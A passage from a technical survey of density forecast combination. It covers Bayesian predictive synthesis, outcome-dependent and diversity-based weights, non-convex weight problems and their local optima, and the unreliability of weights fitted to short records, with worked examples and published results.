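A decision maker who has a model of the outcome can also treat the members' densities as evidence. Aastveit and colleagues trace this idea to Winkler in 1968 and Morris in the 1970s. The decision maker starts with a prior distribution and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the members' densities. This requires a view of how biased and precise the members are and how much their errors have in common, which is hard to specify in full.

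Bayesian predictive synthesis asks for less. Genest and Schervish in 1985 and West and Crosse in 1992 showed that a coherent decision maker who specifies the relationship only in part must use a forecast of the form

$$p(y)=\int \alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\prod_i f_i(x_i)\,dx_1\cdots dx_n .$$

Here $x_i$ is a hidden value that follows member $i$'s density, and the synthesis function $\alpha$ is the distribution the decision maker would give the outcome $y$ if they knew all the hidden values. To simulate the forecast, we draw one value from each member and then draw $y$ from $\alpha$ given those values. If $y$ is set equal to one of the $x_i$, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, the result is the linear pool.

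McAlinn and West's version of 2019 uses a regression:

$$y=\theta_0+\sum_i\theta_i x_i+\nu,\qquad \nu\sim N(0,v).$$

The coefficients and the variance $v$ change gradually over time. Unlike pool weights, the coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, and the intercept $\theta_0$ can correct a bias.

In the two-signal example, forecaster $i$ reports $N(X_i,2)$. With no intercept and the same coefficient $\theta$ on both forecasters, the synthesis gives

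$$N\big(\theta(X_1+X_2),\ 4\theta^2+v\big).$$

With coefficients of 0.5 and $v=0.5$, the forecast is centred on the average of the two means, has the right variance around it, and has an expected log score of −1.62. The best coefficients are about 0.65 each, with $v$ close to zero, and they score −1.55. They sum to 1.3 because each forecaster knows something that the other does not. The linear pool scored −1.69.

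If forecaster 2 always reported a mean that was 1 too high, an intercept of −0.65 would remove the error. If a third forecaster copied the first, an equal-weight pool would give the first signal two thirds of the weight. The regression can split the first forecaster's coefficient between those two forecasters and leave the mean unchanged.

The regression still falls short of the −1.42 that is possible using both signals. Coefficients of 1 would give the right mean, $X_1+X_2$, but adding the draws also adds the forecasters' own variances, so the forecast's variance would be at least 4 instead of 1.

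### Synthesis with outcome-dependent weights

If the synthesis function picks member $k$ with a probability that depends on its own draw, the combined density is

$$p(y)=w_0f_0(y)+\sum_k w_k(y)f_k(y),$$

where $f_0$ is a baseline density that the decision maker supplies. The baseline receives whatever probability the members leave over, so the total is always one and the generalised pool's rescaling is unnecessary.

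Johnson and West (2025) gave each $w_k$ the shape of a bell curve with its own centre, width and maximum height. The heights sum to one, so two members can never both have a weight near one, even in different regions. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) shows how restrictive this is. In its example, the true density consists of the left half of an $N(0,1)$, with a third of the probability, and the right half of an $N(0,4)$, with the other two thirds. The members are the two complete normals. With a very wide baseline, the best bell-shaped weights have an expected log score of −1.957, against −1.958 for constant weights and −1.824 for the true density. A baseline with the same mean and variance as the outcomes raises the score to −1.829, but the baseline then takes 58 per cent of the probability, and it would score −1.849 alone.

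The paper replaces the bell curves with a softmax, the logistic transform that Billio and colleagues apply to their hidden numbers. Each member's number is a linear or quadratic function of its draw. A linear function lets weight shift from one member to another between left and right, and a quadratic one between the centre and the tails. Each member also gets a learned shift and some extra variance to correct errors in its location and width.

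The simulations cover the centre-and-tails and left-and-right examples. In the left-and-right example, the members are now also wrong, with densities $N(0.5,0.64)$ and $N(-0.5,2.56)$. The table gives log scores on 10,000 new outcomes after fitting to 10 or 1,000 outcomes.

| Method | Centre and tails, 10 | Centre and tails, 1,000 | Left and right, 10 | Left and right, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
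| Linear pool | −2.500 | −2.499 | −2.209 | −2.069 |
| Generalised pool | −3.048 | −2.473 | −2.080 | −1.846 |
| Synthesis, bell-shaped weights | −2.626 | −2.501 | −1.995 | −1.828 |
| Synthesis, linear softmax | −2.563 | −2.477 | −1.960 | −1.821 |
| Synthesis, quadratic softmax | −2.531 | −2.469 | −1.948 | −1.823 |

In the centre-and-tails example, the linear pool was best with ten outcomes. The quadratic softmax was best with 1,000, but its gain was only 0.03. The gains in the left-and-right example were larger, but outcome-dependent weights explain little of them, since the bell-shaped weights were nearly constant and still scored within 0.01 of the softmax. All three synthesis methods can shift and widen the members, which the linear pool cannot do, and this probably explains most of these larger gains. Each entry comes from a single simulated data set, so small gaps may be due to chance.

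The real data are an expert's forecasts of revenue at two cinemas. For each film programme the expert gave five quantiles, and the synthesis treats each quantile as a separate member. The softmax versions scored best at both cinemas, on 26 and 21 programmes, but their CRPS was only about 1 to 2 per cent lower than that of a normal distribution fitted to the five quantiles. At one cinema the linear softmax had the best log score, and its weights were almost constant.

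### When forecasters come and go

Fixed weights handle changes in a survey's membership badly. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, but many skip rounds or disappear for years. If the publisher averages the densities it receives each round, the pool can widen because one pessimist has returned, even though nobody has changed their view.

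Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, keep every forecaster in the model and treat a missing forecast as an unknown value, which the regression predicts from the forecasts that arrived.

Suppose two forecasters each have a coefficient of 0.5 and, under the model, both forecasts have mean 2, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the second forecaster skips a round, its predicted value is $2+0.9(x_1-2)$, where $x_1$ is the first forecaster's forecast. The combined forecast becomes $0.1+0.95x_1$, and its variance rises by about 0.05. If the two were uncorrelated, the combined forecast would be $1+0.5x_1$ and the variance would rise by 0.25. When the first forecaster reports 3, the combined mean is 2.95 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Dropping the absent forecaster and rescaling the weights would give 3 in both.

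For a newcomer the calculation is reversed, so the enlarged model must give the same forecast as before once we average over the newcomer's possible values. This condition doesn't determine the newcomer's coefficient, so the forecaster has to choose a prior for it. Johnson and colleagues try prior means of zero, an equal share, and the last value from an earlier spell in the survey.

They test the method on year-ahead euro-area inflation, using the 16 most regular forecasters and 57 quarters after a training period that ends in mid-2010. Its root mean squared error was 7 to 8 per cent lower than with equal weights, and its total log score was 32 to 33 points higher. Filling each gap with the forecaster's last submission lowered the total log score by 8 points. Most of the gain over equal weights came during the pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed. In the middle of the sample,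 the method temporarily lost ground to equal weights.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of how the model treats missing forecasters, because the regression also has an intercept and can learn its own variance, unlike an equal-weight pool. During the inflation surge the model moved much of its weight to the intercept, so part of the gain probably came from correcting a bias that the forecasters shared.

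The results also depend on the correlation the model assumes between forecasters. Johnson and colleagues set it to 0.99 in the main test. With a correlation of zero, the error for inflation was 13 to 16 per cent larger than with equal weights, although the log score was still about 30 points better. For unemployment forecasts from the same survey, however, zero correlation cut the error by 30 to 38 per cent, while 0.99 left it between 5 per cent smaller and 7 per cent larger. A forecaster would have had to know in advance which setting suited which variable.

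### Rewarding members that differ

The random walk in Billio and colleagues' method contains no information about where the weights will go next. Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, add a signal that is available before the outcome, namely how much each member's current forecast differs from the others. A member's diversity is its share of all the squared gaps between forecasts. If three models forecast oil at 60, 62 and 70 dollars, their shares are 0.31, 0.20 and 0.49. The hidden numbers then follow

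$$x_{k,t}=\theta_{0,t}+\theta_{1,t}\,x_{k,t-1}+\theta_{2,t}\,\text{diversity}_{k,t}+\text{noise},$$

and the filter estimates the three coefficients along with the weights. The coefficient on diversity was positive in every application, so the model furthest from the others gained weight.

The main test covers the real price of oil from 1992 to August 2024, with five models.

| Method | CRPS, 1 month | CRPS, 6 months | Root mean squared error, 1 month | Root mean squared error, 6 months |
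|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in price | 1.131 | 2.857 | 2.331 | 6.569 |
| Equal weights | 1.230 | 3.159 | 2.235 | 6.413 |
| Time-varying weights | 0.598 | 1.568 | 1.507 | 5.218 |
| Time-varying weights with diversity | 0.511 | 1.284 | 1.337 | 4.682 |

Diversity lowered the CRPS of the time-varying weights by 15 to 18 per cent. For US GDP growth, however, the CRPS was slightly worse with diversity than without it, which Luo and colleagues attribute to starting values chosen to suit inflation. When the oil price collapsed in 2008 and 2009, the point forecasts of both time-varying methods became less accurate relative to the no-change forecast, especially three and six months ahead. Luo and colleagues chose the starting values by a grid search for the lowest CRPS and do not mention a separate sample for it, so the gains may come partly from tuning.

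The larger gap in the table, between the two time-varying methods and everything else, raises a more serious doubt. A 43 per cent cut in the error of the no-change forecast one month ahead would be remarkable for the oil price, particularly as no single model cut it by more than 4 per cent. In Luo and colleagues' printed algorithm, the filter updates and resamples the particles with the outcome $y_t$ before it averages their weights to predict $y_t$. If the program followed that order, the forecasts used information that was not yet available. In the two-particle example, where the outcome is 2.8, the forecast is 2.0 with the weights from before the update and 2.57 with the updated weights.

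Billio and colleagues' equations use only past outcomes for each forecast. But when Luo and colleagues reran the method on the same US data, they got almost the same errors as the original (0.25 against 0.26 for inflation), so the order of the steps would be worth checking in the original too.

### Parameters, priors and simulation error

A fixed linear pool of six models has five free weights. The GDP and inflation application has twelve hidden numbers in every quarter, plus the variances that control how fast they change. The quadratic softmax has five parameters for each member, three for its weight function and two for its shift and extra variance. With so many unknowns, different combinations of values can fit the past equally well. For example, a shift in a member's location can have the same effect as a change in its weight function, and the 2026 paper on outcome-dependent synthesis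 uses informative priors to distinguish them. According to the paper, the method's success depends critically on the priors for the softmax coefficients.

The estimates come from simulation, so two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. Billio and colleagues ran their filter ten times at every setting of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ they tried, and the softmax method takes 100,000 simulation steps for each fit. The likelihoods of these models can have more than one peak. The models also lack the check available for the linear pool under the log score, where one average per member shows how far the current weights' score is from the best possible.

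The simulation can also fail outright. If the synthesis function sets the outcome exactly equal to one member's draw, a simple sampler that alternates between choosing the member and drawing the values never switches members. Once it has chosen member 2, member 2's draw must equal the outcome, and given that draw, the sampler can only choose member 2 again. The softmax method avoids this problem because its extra variance means the outcome no longer has to match any draw exactly.

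## Weight problems with several local optima

The flexible models of the previous section can have several likelihood peaks, but much simpler combinations can also have local optima. The four sources are a score that does not suit the pool, a target based on calibration, extra parameters fitted together with the weights, and nonlinear constraints or weight functions.

### Pools that do not suit the score

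In an earlier example, the quantile average scored worse than both of its members. Forecasts A and B are normal and centred on the outcome. A has a standard deviation of 1 on the first day and 3 on the second, and B has the reverse. With weight $w$ on A, the quantile average has standard deviations of $3-2w$ and $1+2w$, so its total log score is

$$-\log(3-2w)-\log(1+2w)-\log 2\pi .$$

| Weight on A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
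|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | −2.94 | −3.16 | −3.22 | −3.16 | −2.94 |
| Linear pool | −2.94 | −2.71 | −2.65 | −2.71 | −2.94 |

The quantile average has two equally good optima, one at each end of the weight range, and its worst score is at equal weights. Its score is convex in $w$, since the second derivative, $4/(3-2w)^2+4/(1+2w)^2$, is positive everywhere. This happens because the log score's term $-\log\sigma$ is convex in the standard deviation $\sigma$, which is linear in the weights here.

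Outcomes far from the centre have the opposite effect. If both members have the same centre and the outcome misses it by $e$, the score is $-\log\sigma-e^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is

$$\frac1{\sigma^2}-\frac{3e^2}{\sigma^4},$$

which is positive only if $\sigma^2$ exceeds $3e^2$. If the pool's variance is right, $e^2$ equals $\sigma^2$ on average, and the average second derivative is $-2/\sigma^2$. Separate optima are therefore mainly a risk when the forecasts are much too wide, or when the record is so short that most outcomes happen to fall near the centre.

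The logarithmic pool has a similar problem under the CRPS. Suppose one member issues $N(0,1)$ and the other $N(0,4)$, and they swap forecasts on the second day. If the outcome is 2.5 on both days, the pool's total CRPS is 3.51 when either member has all the weight, 3.55 when one has 0.9, and 3.62 at equal weights. Lower is better, so the optima are again at the two ends. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the score of each pool, linear or logarithmic, is concave in the weights under some scoring rules but not others.

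### Calibration as the target

Gánics (2017), in *Optimal density forecast combinations*, chooses the linear pool's weights to make its past PIT values as close to uniform as possible. Let $\Psi(r)$ be the share of PIT values at or below $r$, minus $r$, so that $\Psi$ is zero everywhere if the values are exactly uniform. Gánics minimises one of three standard distances. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest absolute value of $\Psi$, the Cramér-von Mises distance is $\int\Psi(r)^2dr$, and the Anderson-Darling distance is $\int\Psi(r)^2/[r(1-r)]\,dr$, which counts deviations in the tails more heavily.

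The linear pool's PIT is the weighted average of its members' PITs, so it is linear in the weights. Convexity fails at the next step, when we sort the values to compare them with a uniform distribution. For $n$ outcomes, let $u_{(1)}\le\dots\le u_{(n)}$ be the sorted PIT values. The Cramér-von Mises distance is then

$$\frac1{12n^2}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(u_{(i)}-\frac{2i-1}{2n}\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose A's PITs for two outcomes are 0.2 and 0.8, and B's are 0.8 and 0.2. With weight $w$ on A, the pool's PITs are $0.8-0.6w$ and $0.2+0.6w$. The distance from uniformity is smallest when the PITs are 0.25 and 0.75, which happens at $w=1/12$ and $w=11/12$. The distance is 0.021 at both optima, 0.023 at either end, and 0.083 at $w=1/2$, where both PITs are 0.5. The other two distances have the same pair of optima in this example.

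If we fix which outcome to match with 0.25 and which with 0.75, the distance is a parabola in $w$ with one minimum. Sorting always gives the better match, so the actual distance at each $w$ is the lower of two parabolas. With more outcomes there are more possible matches, and the distance can have many local minima.

A small change in the record can move the best weight from one local optimum to another. Suppose a third outcome has a PIT of 0.4 under A and 0.5 under B. The best weight on A is then 0. If the PIT is instead 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B, the best weight on A is 1.

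Calibrated members cause a more basic problem, which a longer record doesn't solve. Each calibrated member has uniform PITs, so giving it all the weight is optimal when the target is PIT uniformity. Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem implies that a mixture of such members is usually too wide. In the example of two forecasters who each see one signal, this target would therefore put all the weight on one of them, although the equal-weight pool has the better expected log score.

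Gánics gives an example in which each outcome depends on the previous two. One forecaster uses both past values and the other only the latest, and each reports the correct distribution given that information. Both forecasts have uniform PITs, so the target can't separate them. With Gánics's coefficients, the better-informed forecast has a variance of 1 and the other 1.10, a difference of about 0.05 in expected log score. Gánics proves that the estimated weights converge to the best ones as the record grows, but the proof assumes that there is only one best set of weights, which is not true in this example.

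The main argument for the target, made by Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021) in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, is that all users prefer the correctly calibrated density, whatever their loss function. That is true of the correct distribution given all available information, but uniform PITs are a much weaker condition, as the signal-and-noise example showed.

### Gánics's simulations and industrial production

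Gánics tests the three distances and Hall and Mitchell's log score weights on simulated data. In the main design, outcomes come from a mixture of two normal forecasts with variances 1 and 9 and weights 0.4 and 0.6. A third, irrelevant forecast is a single normal density with the same mean and variance as the mixture, so it differs from the truth only in shape. The table gives the average weight on this irrelevant forecast over 2,000 simulations, where the correct weight is zero.

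| Outcomes in the record | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Cramér-von Mises | Anderson-Darling | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance depends only on the largest gap, so it uses less of the information in the record and its weights improve slowly. Anderson-Darling and log score weights performed about equally well. When the two true components covered separate ranges of outcomes, all four methods were accurate with only 80 observations. The true weights in these designs are unique, so the simulations do not test the target when several members are calibrated.

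In the application, Gánics forecasts monthly growth in US industrial production, one month ahead, from March 1985 to February 2016. Of the five regressions, one uses only past growth, and the other four each add one of housing permits, an index of new orders, stock returns and the spread on corporate bonds. Gánics refits the weights every month to the previous 180 forecasts. The table gives p-values from two tests of uniform PITs, where a low value is evidence against uniformity. It also gives the squared error of the mean forecast relative to that of the regression on past growth alone.

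| Method | p-value, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | p-value, Cramér-von Mises | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Darling weights | 0.38 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Log score weights | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Equal weights | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Single model chosen by the Bayesian information criterion | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Approximate Bayesian model averaging | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Past growth only | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

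The Anderson-Darling weights, which are chosen to make the PITs close to uniform, brought them closest, but their mean forecast was no more accurate than that of the simplest regression. The log score weights cut the squared error by 7 per cent.

The Anderson-Darling weights moved from new orders to housing permits in the early 2000s, and then towards bond spreads and stock returns during and after the financial crisis. Gánics interprets these shifts as evidence of which variables were driving output. That may be right, but when several local optima have similar values, a few new observations can also cause large shifts. The log score weights instead increasingly favoured stock returns after 1995.

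### Extra parameters

The beta-transformed linear pool passes the pooled CDF through a beta CDF with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $f$ and $F$ are the linear pool's density and CDF at the outcome, the log score is

$$\log f+(\alpha-1)\log F+(\beta-1)\log(1-F)-\log K(\alpha,\beta),$$

where $K$ is the constant that makes the beta density integrate to one. Both $f$ and $F$ are linear in the weights. For fixed values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that are at least 1, each term that depends on the weights is the logarithm of a linear function times a non-negative number, so the score is concave in the weights. For fixed weights, the second and third terms are linear in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\log K$ is convex in them, so the score is concave in the two parameters.

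The score is not jointly concave in the weights and parameters, because it contains products such as $(\alpha-1)\log F$, in which both $\alpha$ and $F$ vary. A parameter below 1 also makes the corresponding term convex in the weights instead of concave.

A four-day example has two kinds of local optimum. The two members, A and B, issue normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 1. On the first day, the outcome is 1.645 below A's mean and 1.645 above B's, and on the second day the positions are reversed. On the last two days the members issue identical forecasts, and the outcomes fall at their 25 and 75 per cent quantiles. A and B give each day's outcome the same density, so the ordinary linear pool has the same score at every weight.

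With equal weights, the pool's PITs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. The best beta parameters are both about 3.7, and the transformation raises the score by 0.35 a day. With all the weight on A, the PITs are 0.05, 0.95, 0.25 and 0.75, the best parameters are both about 0.67, and the gain is only 0.07. Putting all the weight on A is still a local optimum. A beta density with both parameters below 1 is highest near 0 and 1, so moving a little weight to B pulls the first two PITs towards the centre and lowers the score.

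Gneiting and Ranjan fit all the parameters together with a version of Newton's method, and switch to a constrained search if a weight becomes negative. In all three data sets, their fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were between 1.08 and 1.49, where the score is concave in the weights. They would therefore have found the best weights for those values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, though this does not prove that they found the best optimum over all the parameters.

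For the spread-adjusted pool, the weight problem is convex when the width factor $c$ is fixed, but the score may have several peaks as $c$ varies. Suppose two members are standard normal in shape. One has a weight of 0.01 and a median 0.1 from the outcome, and the other has a weight of 0.99 and a median 3 from the outcome. With these weights, the score has one peak near $c=0.1$, where the first member fits the outcome closely, and another near $c=3$.

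### Constraints on the pool's shape

Pauwels and colleagues maximise the log score subject to limits on the pool's skewness and kurtosis. The score is still concave, so any separate optima must come from the shape of the set of permitted weights.

In the earlier example of two t-distributions centred on −5 and 1, each member has a kurtosis of 9, and the equal-weight pool has a kurtosis of 1.7. If the pool's kurtosis must be at least 5, the weight on the first member must be below about 0.13 or above about 0.87. If the best weight without the constraint is 0.4, the constrained problem has two local optima, at about 0.13 and about 0.87. A search that starts in one range and takes only small steps that satisfy the constraint never reaches the other range.

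This can't happen in Pauwels and colleagues' S&P 500 application, because all its members have a mean of zero. The pool's variance and fourth moment are then both linear in the weights, and the kurtosis constraint is

$$\sum_i w_i\kappa_i\sigma_i^4\ \ge\ \kappa_{\min}\Big(\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2\Big)^2,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the kurtosis of member $i$. The left side is linear and the right side is convex, so an average of two permitted sets of weights is also permitted. The same argument covers the skewness constraint when its threshold has the same sign as the skewness of recent returns. In that case the problem is convex even though the constraints are not linear.

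The search starts from a mixture of the models that individually satisfy the constraints, with weights fitted using a score that focuses on the tails. If these models have equal means, the starting mixture also satisfies the constraints. If their means differ, it may not, as happens with the t-distributions.

The score that focuses on the tails is concave in the weights. For outcomes inside the chosen region, it uses the logarithm of the pool's density, and for all other outcomes, the logarithm of the probability that the pool puts outside the region. The density and the probability are both linear in the weights, so their logarithms are concave. A forecaster who cares mainly about extreme losses can therefore target the tail without creating local optima that are not global.

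### Weight functions

A logistic transform does not create local optima if the weights are constant. Writing $w=e^x/(1+e^x)$ only relabels the weights, so a curve with one peak in $w$ also has one peak in $x$. If the best weight is 0 or 1, that peak is at $x=-\infty$ or $x=+\infty$, respectively.

If the weights depend on a signal $z_t$, the same parameter sets a different weight on each occasion. Suppose member 1's weight is $e^{bz_t}/(1+e^{bz_t})$, and let $p_t$ be the probability, given the outcome, that it came from member 1. The second derivative of the log score with respect to $b$ is

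$$\sum_t z_t^2\big[p_t(1-p_t)-w_t(1-w_t)\big].$$

A term is positive if $p_t$ is closer to one half than $w_t$, meaning that the outcome makes it less clear which member produced it.

For example, suppose the signal is 4 on the first day and 1 on the second. Member 1's density at the outcome is twice member 2's on the first day and half member 2's on the second. The best value of $b$ is about 0.6, where the total log score is 0.26 above that of member 2 alone. But a search that starts at $b=-1$ keeps lowering $b$ until all the weight is on member 2, which gives no gain over member 2 alone.

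A weight function can also serve a different purpose. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters gives densities for growth and inflation in the current and next calendar years, while many users want a forecast for the next four quarters. Ganics and colleagues combine the two densities, and the weight on the current year in quarter $q$ is

$$w_q=\exp(\theta_1q+\theta_2q^2).$$

With $\theta_1=-0.2$ and $\theta_2=-0.05$, for example, the weights are 0.78, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20 over the four quarters. The function needs only two parameters for four weights, so both can be estimated from the outcomes of all four quarters together, and the constraints on them prevent the weight from rising during the year. The problem combines a nonlinear weight function with a calibration target, the Anderson-Darling distance, which Ganics and colleagues minimise with a numerical search.

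When the thresholds are fixed, the generalised pool's density before rescaling is linear in its coefficients. But if the members' densities change over time, the score also includes $-\log Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the area by which the forecaster rescales the pool on occasion $t$. This term is convex in the coefficients, so the score may not be concave. Moving a threshold also makes the score jump when past outcomes switch from one region to another.

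### Which combinations are convex

The table lists the main pools under the two scores. "Non-convex" means that convexity can fail, though not necessarily in every data set. For instance, the logarithmic pool's CRPS is convex in the weights if all the members are normal with the same variance.

| Pool | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Convex | Convex |
| Logarithmic pool | Convex | Non-convex |
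| Quantile average | Non-convex | Convex |
| Angular average below 90° | Non-convex | Convex for a fixed angle |
| Spread-adjusted linear pool | Convex for a fixed $c$ | Convex for a fixed $c$ |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | Convex in the weights for fixed $\alpha,\beta\ge1$, and in $\alpha,\beta$ for fixed weights | Non-convex |
| Linear pool with coefficients by region | Convex for fixed regions if the members' densities do not change | Convex for fixed regions if the members' densities do not change |
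| Linear pool with logistic weights driven by a signal | Non-convex | Non-convex |

Calibration targets such as the Cramér-von Mises distance are non-convex even for the linear pool.

### Searching from many starting points

The most general remedy is to run a local search from many starting points and keep the best result. Gánics uses a derivative-free search, with 25 starting points in the simulations and 50 in the application.

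Starting the search from many random points does not guarantee finding the best optimum, but we can calculate the chance of success if we know what share of the possible weights leads a search there. If that share is a tenth, the chance that every starting point misses it is 7 per cent with 25 points and 0.5 per cent with 50. If it is a twentieth, the chances are 28 and 8 per cent. In practice nobody knows the share, and with many members it may be very small.

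Gánics avoids derivatives because the share of PIT values below a given level is a step function of the weights. The Cramér-von Mises distance is smoother and consists of parabolas joined at kinks. With two members, we can minimize it exactly. Each pair of PITs changes order at most once as the weight moves from 0 to 1, so 180 months of data give at most 16,110 kinks, and we can find the lowest point of each parabola between them.

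### Grids and alternating steps

A grid over all the weights finds the best optimum to within the grid's spacing, but it soon becomes too large as members are added. In steps of 0.01, five members have 4.6 million possible sets of weights and ten have about four trillion. Gánics considers grids infeasible with five to ten models. Five would be manageable for a single record on a modern computer, but the application refits the weights for 372 months.

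A grid works much better if it covers only the parameters that make the problem nonconvex. For the spread-adjusted pool, the forecaster can try 41 values of $c$ between 0.4 and 1.2, solve the convex weight problem at each, and keep the best. This gives the global optimum within that range, up to the grid spacing. For the beta-transformed pool, a grid of 41 values from 1 to 3 for each parameter requires solving 1,681 convex problems. The grid excludes values below 1, which widen the pool, but a forecaster with calibrated members would rarely need them. With only two members, it is easier to use a grid over the weight and solve for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at each point, which does not restrict their range.

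Alternating maximisation also uses the convex parts of the problem. The forecaster finds the best weights for the current $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for those weights, and repeats. The score never falls, but the procedure can stop at an inferior local optimum. In the four-day example, it reaches the best solution if the starting weight on A is between about 0.07 and 0.93. Outside this range, it finds beta parameters below 1 and then puts all the weight on one member. Equal weights are therefore a better starting point here than putting all the weight on the member with the best record.

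### Averaging over the optima

Posterior simulation draws many sets of parameters, in proportion to how well they explain the data and fit the prior, and averages the resulting forecasts instead of relying on one optimum. With enough draws, it covers every peak of the posterior in proportion to its probability, but a simulation of practical length may stay near one peak.

Averaging the forecasts from several optima can help or hurt, depending on the pool. In the two-day example with the quantile average, the two optima put all the weight on A or all of it on B. Averaging those two forecasts gives their equal-weight linear pool, which has a total log score of −2.65, compared with −2.94 at either optimum. A linear pool's log score is never worse than the average of its members' log scores, so this is a reasonable way to handle tied optima under the log score.

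Averaging the linear pools found at different local optima can be the worst possible choice for a calibration target. The average of two linear pools is the linear pool with the average weights. In the example with optima at 1/12 and 11/12, this is the equal-weight pool, which maximizes the Cramér-von Mises distance.

Some tied optima give the same forecast, so it doesn't matter which one the search finds. In the beta mixture pool, for example, exchanging the labels of two components leaves the forecast unchanged, so every optimum with two different components has another with the same score.

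### Changing the pool or the score

Without a grid search, the only way to guarantee a global optimum is to change the problem to a convex one. A forecaster who wants a quantile average can fit its weights by CRPS, and one who uses the log score can choose the linear or logarithmic pool. For a less common score, Neyman and Roughgarden's matching pool has a score that is concave in the weights whenever the pool exists. They show that it exists for the spherical, quadratic and log scores.

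In the earlier counterexample with the spherical score, the matching pool is about (0.114, 0.886) and scores 0.128. The members' average score is 0.121, and the linear pool scored below that.

The drawback of switching is that the new problem may not reflect what the forecaster cares about. This mattered little in Gánics's simulations, where the log score and the Anderson-Darling distance gave almost equally accurate weights. In the industrial production forecasts, the log score weights gave a more accurate mean and the Anderson-Darling weights gave more uniform PITs. A forecaster who needs both can fit the linear pool by log score, then hold the weights fixed and correct the pool's calibration. Under the log score, fitting a beta transformation in the second step is also a convex problem, although the two steps together may score slightly worse than the best joint fit.

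## Weights estimated from short records

The weights that score best on the past record only estimate the best weights for future outcomes, so they can still produce a poor forecast. With a short record, the estimate can be so far off that the pool scores worse on new outcomes than an equally weighted pool or one member alone. This can happen even with the linear pool under the log score, where concavity ensures that a search finds the best weights for that record.

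### The cost of fitting a weight

In the earlier three-outcome example, the linear pool's best weight on forecast A was 0.583. Suppose each new occasion repeats one of those three outcomes, chosen at random with equal probability. Equal weights then lose only about 0.003 per outcome compared with the best weight. A weight fitted to 20 past outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the pool that uses it loses about 0.025 per new outcome on average, nine times as much as the equal-weight pool.

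A simple approximation shows when fitting pays. Let $I$ be the average squared relative gap between the two members' densities, which is also the curvature of the average log score at its peak. If the occasions are independent, a weight fitted to $T$ outcomes has a variance of about $1/(TI)$. A weight that is off by $e$ lowers the expected score by about $Ie^2/2$, so the expected loss is

$$\frac I2\cdot\frac1{TI}=\frac1{2T}.$$

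The loss doesn't depend on $I$. If $n$ members all belong in the best pool, it becomes $(n-1)/(2T)$. With 50 past outcomes, that is 0.01 per forecast for two members and 0.09 for ten.

Equal weights lose $I(w^*-\tfrac12)^2/2$ relative to the best weight $w^*$. Fitting the weight therefore does better than equal weights on average only if $w^*$ is more than one standard error from one half. In the example, this requires a record of about 180 outcomes.

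### All the weight on one member

Short records often produce a corner solution, in which one member gets all the weight. With a single past outcome, all the weight always goes to the member that gave that outcome the highest density.

With two past outcomes, one member still usually gets all the weight. Suppose A's density was 10 per cent higher than B's on the first occasion and 8 per cent lower on the second. The two-occasion formula of Vasnev and Pauwels gives A a weight of 1.25, but weights cannot exceed 1, so A gets all the weight. If A's density had been 11 per cent lower on the second occasion, B would have received all the weight. Vasnev and Pauwels calculate that both members get some weight in 2.9 per cent of cases if A's relative advantage on each occasion is equally likely to take any value up to 10 per cent either way. The share is 6.9 per cent if the advantage can be up to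 30 per cent either way.

It is hard for a member with a poor record to regain weight in the pool. If A's density was 10 per cent below B's on each of ten occasions, it must be more than double B's on the eleventh for A to get any weight.

Vasnev and Pauwels simulate longer records for two closely matched forecasts, A and B, 10,000 times. A's relative advantage has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. After 36 occasions, only about 30 per cent of the records gave both forecasts some weight, and that share took more than 200 occasions to reach one half. It could never have gone much higher, because A's density relative to B's averages exactly 1 in this design. By the test given earlier, A then adds nothing to B, so the best long-run weight on A is zero, and about half of all records correctly give A no weight. Vasnev and Pauwels instead treat the result as slow convergence.

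The simulation with ten forecasts is stronger evidence against the fitted weights. The ten are statistically interchangeable, so equal weights are best, yet after 36 occasions fitting still assigned all the weight to one forecast in about half of the records.

Corners are rarer when the members differ more and both are useful. In another set of simulations, the data switched between two time-series models, both in the pool. With a switch every five periods, the weights were in a corner in 10 per cent of records after 24 periods and in almost none after 36. With random switches, the share after 24 periods was about 20 per cent.

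Vasnev and Pauwels noticed the problem while forecasting whether the US Federal Reserve would cut, hold or raise its target interest rate. They combined four models, each with one predictor. For the first 41 of 67 forecasts, the optimised pool gave all the weight to the model that used unemployment claims. From May 2002 to April 2010, that model alone had an average log score of −1.10. The optimised pool scored −0.88, better than any single model but slightly worse than equal weights, at −0.86. Weights inversely proportional to the size of each model's average log score did best, at −0.83.

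Pauwels and Vasnev recommend reserving at least 36 observations for fitting the weights, separate from the data used to estimate the members. That may be enough for two members that differ clearly, but their simulation shows it is too few for ten similar ones. In the published version, *A note on the estimation of optimal weights for density forecast combinations* (2016), they conclude more generally that simple alternatives often beat the optimised weights when the record is short.

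### The forecast combination puzzle

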